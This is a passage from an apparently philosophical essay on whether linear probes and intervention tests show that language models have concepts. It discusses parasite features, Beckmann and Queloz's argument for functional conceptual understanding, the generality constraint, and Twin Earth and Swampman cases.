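Restricting the map to linear functions does not fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a direction can pass an intervention test even though the model never uses the information the direction seems to carry. Its example is a false rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent model of English follows this rule, so no intervention should make such a model appear to follow it.

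Suppose, however, that one direction in the model separates texts about men from texts about women, another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, and the model never connects the two. A linear map can still combine both directions into a single feature. Copying this feature from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man then also moves the activation along the direction for number, so the verb becomes plural. The model appears to use gender to choose the verb, but the connection comes from the researcher's map. Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in real language models, in one task about grammatical agreement and another about adding two-digit numbers.

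A model might have one direction that separates texts about ducks from other texts but that its later layers don't use, and another that makes it more likely to output "quack". If the probe's direction, w, contained some of each, adding w would make the model output "quack" more often, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had used its information about ducks.

Changing the two directions separately is a sensible precaution. If the researcher removes only the direction that separates texts about ducks from other texts, and the model's answers about ducks stay the same, then the model was not using that direction. Removing a direction is often a better test than adding one, because adding one can produce an output through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching an algorithm's behaviour under intervention is necessary but not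 sufficient for finding a feature that the model uses.

### Do features amount to conceptual understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz think that work on features, despite its problems, supports a positive answer about concepts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Understanding something involves grasping how its aspects are connected.
2. A concept connects the different ways in which a thing can appear, by bringing them under a single representation.
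3. Features such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge do the same.
4. These features also affect what the model does, and they can be right or wrong about an input because training has given them a function.
5. So a model with such features has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish this from two more demanding kinds of understanding. One is connecting features to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The other is finding a principle that unifies many facts. They also accept that models rely on memorised passages and crude shortcuts, often alongside these better mechanisms. They therefore ask which mechanism produces a particular answer, rather than whether models in general understand.

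A feature might correlate with the bridge without being about it, since any system that compresses text efficiently will have internal states that correlate with whatever the text describes. One reply is that the bridge feature is more than a correlate because steering it changes the output. But parasite features also change the output, which weakens this reply. The range of inputs that activate the bridge feature is better evidence, because it would be a strange coincidence if a state unrelated to the bridge responded to its name, descriptions of it and photographs of it.

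A more serious difficulty is that a feature by itself does not meet the generality constraint. Suppose a model reads that the duck is hungry and the heron is asleep, and its features for ducks, herons, hunger and sleep all become active. The same four features would become active if it read that the duck was asleep and the heron was hungry. To think that the duck is hungry, the model also needs to represent which animal is in which state. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that this belongs to their second kind of understanding. But if having the concept DUCK means being able to think thoughts about ducks, a duck feature is at most one part of having it.

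How much the argument establishes also depends on the criterion for having a concept. Someone who thinks functional role settles which concepts an agent has could accept that a duck feature with the right connections to other features is the concept DUCK. A follower of Fodor would ask whether the feature is active when the model thinks about ducks or only when it reads about them. A researcher could look into this by asking the model to name a farm bird that swims and checking whether the duck feature becomes active before the word "duck" appears.

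### What the inside of an agent leaves open

Internal evidence can distinguish agents whose behaviour is the same. For example, to spoil only the answers that Block's look-up machine gives about ducks, a researcher would have to find and alter every stored conversation that mentions ducks. In a neural network, removing a single direction might be enough.

Beckmann and Queloz describe a less fanciful example, which a researcher discovered after forgetting to stop training a network before going on holiday. For a long time, the network seemed only to memorise its training examples, but then it abruptly began to solve new ones. Networks usually become simpler inside when this happens. The network could give the same answers to its training examples before and after the change, but it produced them in different ways.

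Interventions could even help distinguish the agent that sorts triangles by their angles from the one that sorts them by their sides. Both agents would classify every figure the same way, but a researcher might find that removing information about the number of sides stopped one from recognising triangles and left the other unaffected. This would be a reason to credit only the affected agent with sorting by CLOSED TRILATERAL.

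Failing to find a duck direction is some evidence that a model lacks DUCK, but finding one that passes all four steps is stronger evidence that the model has it. The search may have failed because the researcher looked at the wrong layer, or because the model stores information about ducks in a form that a linear probe can't read. More complicated probes would catch more of these cases, but they would also bring back the false positives that linear probes were meant to avoid.

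A direction that passes every step might still represent a property of texts rather than of birds, because the probe's labels recorded whether a text was about a duck. Harding notes that the properties in such studies can usually be understood as linguistic. Harding also defines representation relative to a task that the researcher specifies, which sets aside the question of how a model's states could refer to the world.

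For the same reason, none of these methods can distinguish agents who differ only in their surroundings or history. The birdwatchers on Earth and Twin Earth have identical brains, so a probe for one would work just as well on the other, and any intervention would affect both in the same way. A researcher on Earth would label the probe "duck" because there are ducks on Earth's ponds, while a researcher on Twin Earth would give an identical probe the same label but mean the other birds. Because the label's meaning comes from the researcher's surroundings, the measurements could not be used to correct it.

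Probes and interventions would also give identical results for Davidson and Swampman, and for two copies of a language model that reached the same weights through different kinds of training. If such agents have different concepts, the evidence is in their surroundings, in the training records or in the usage of the people they learned their words from.
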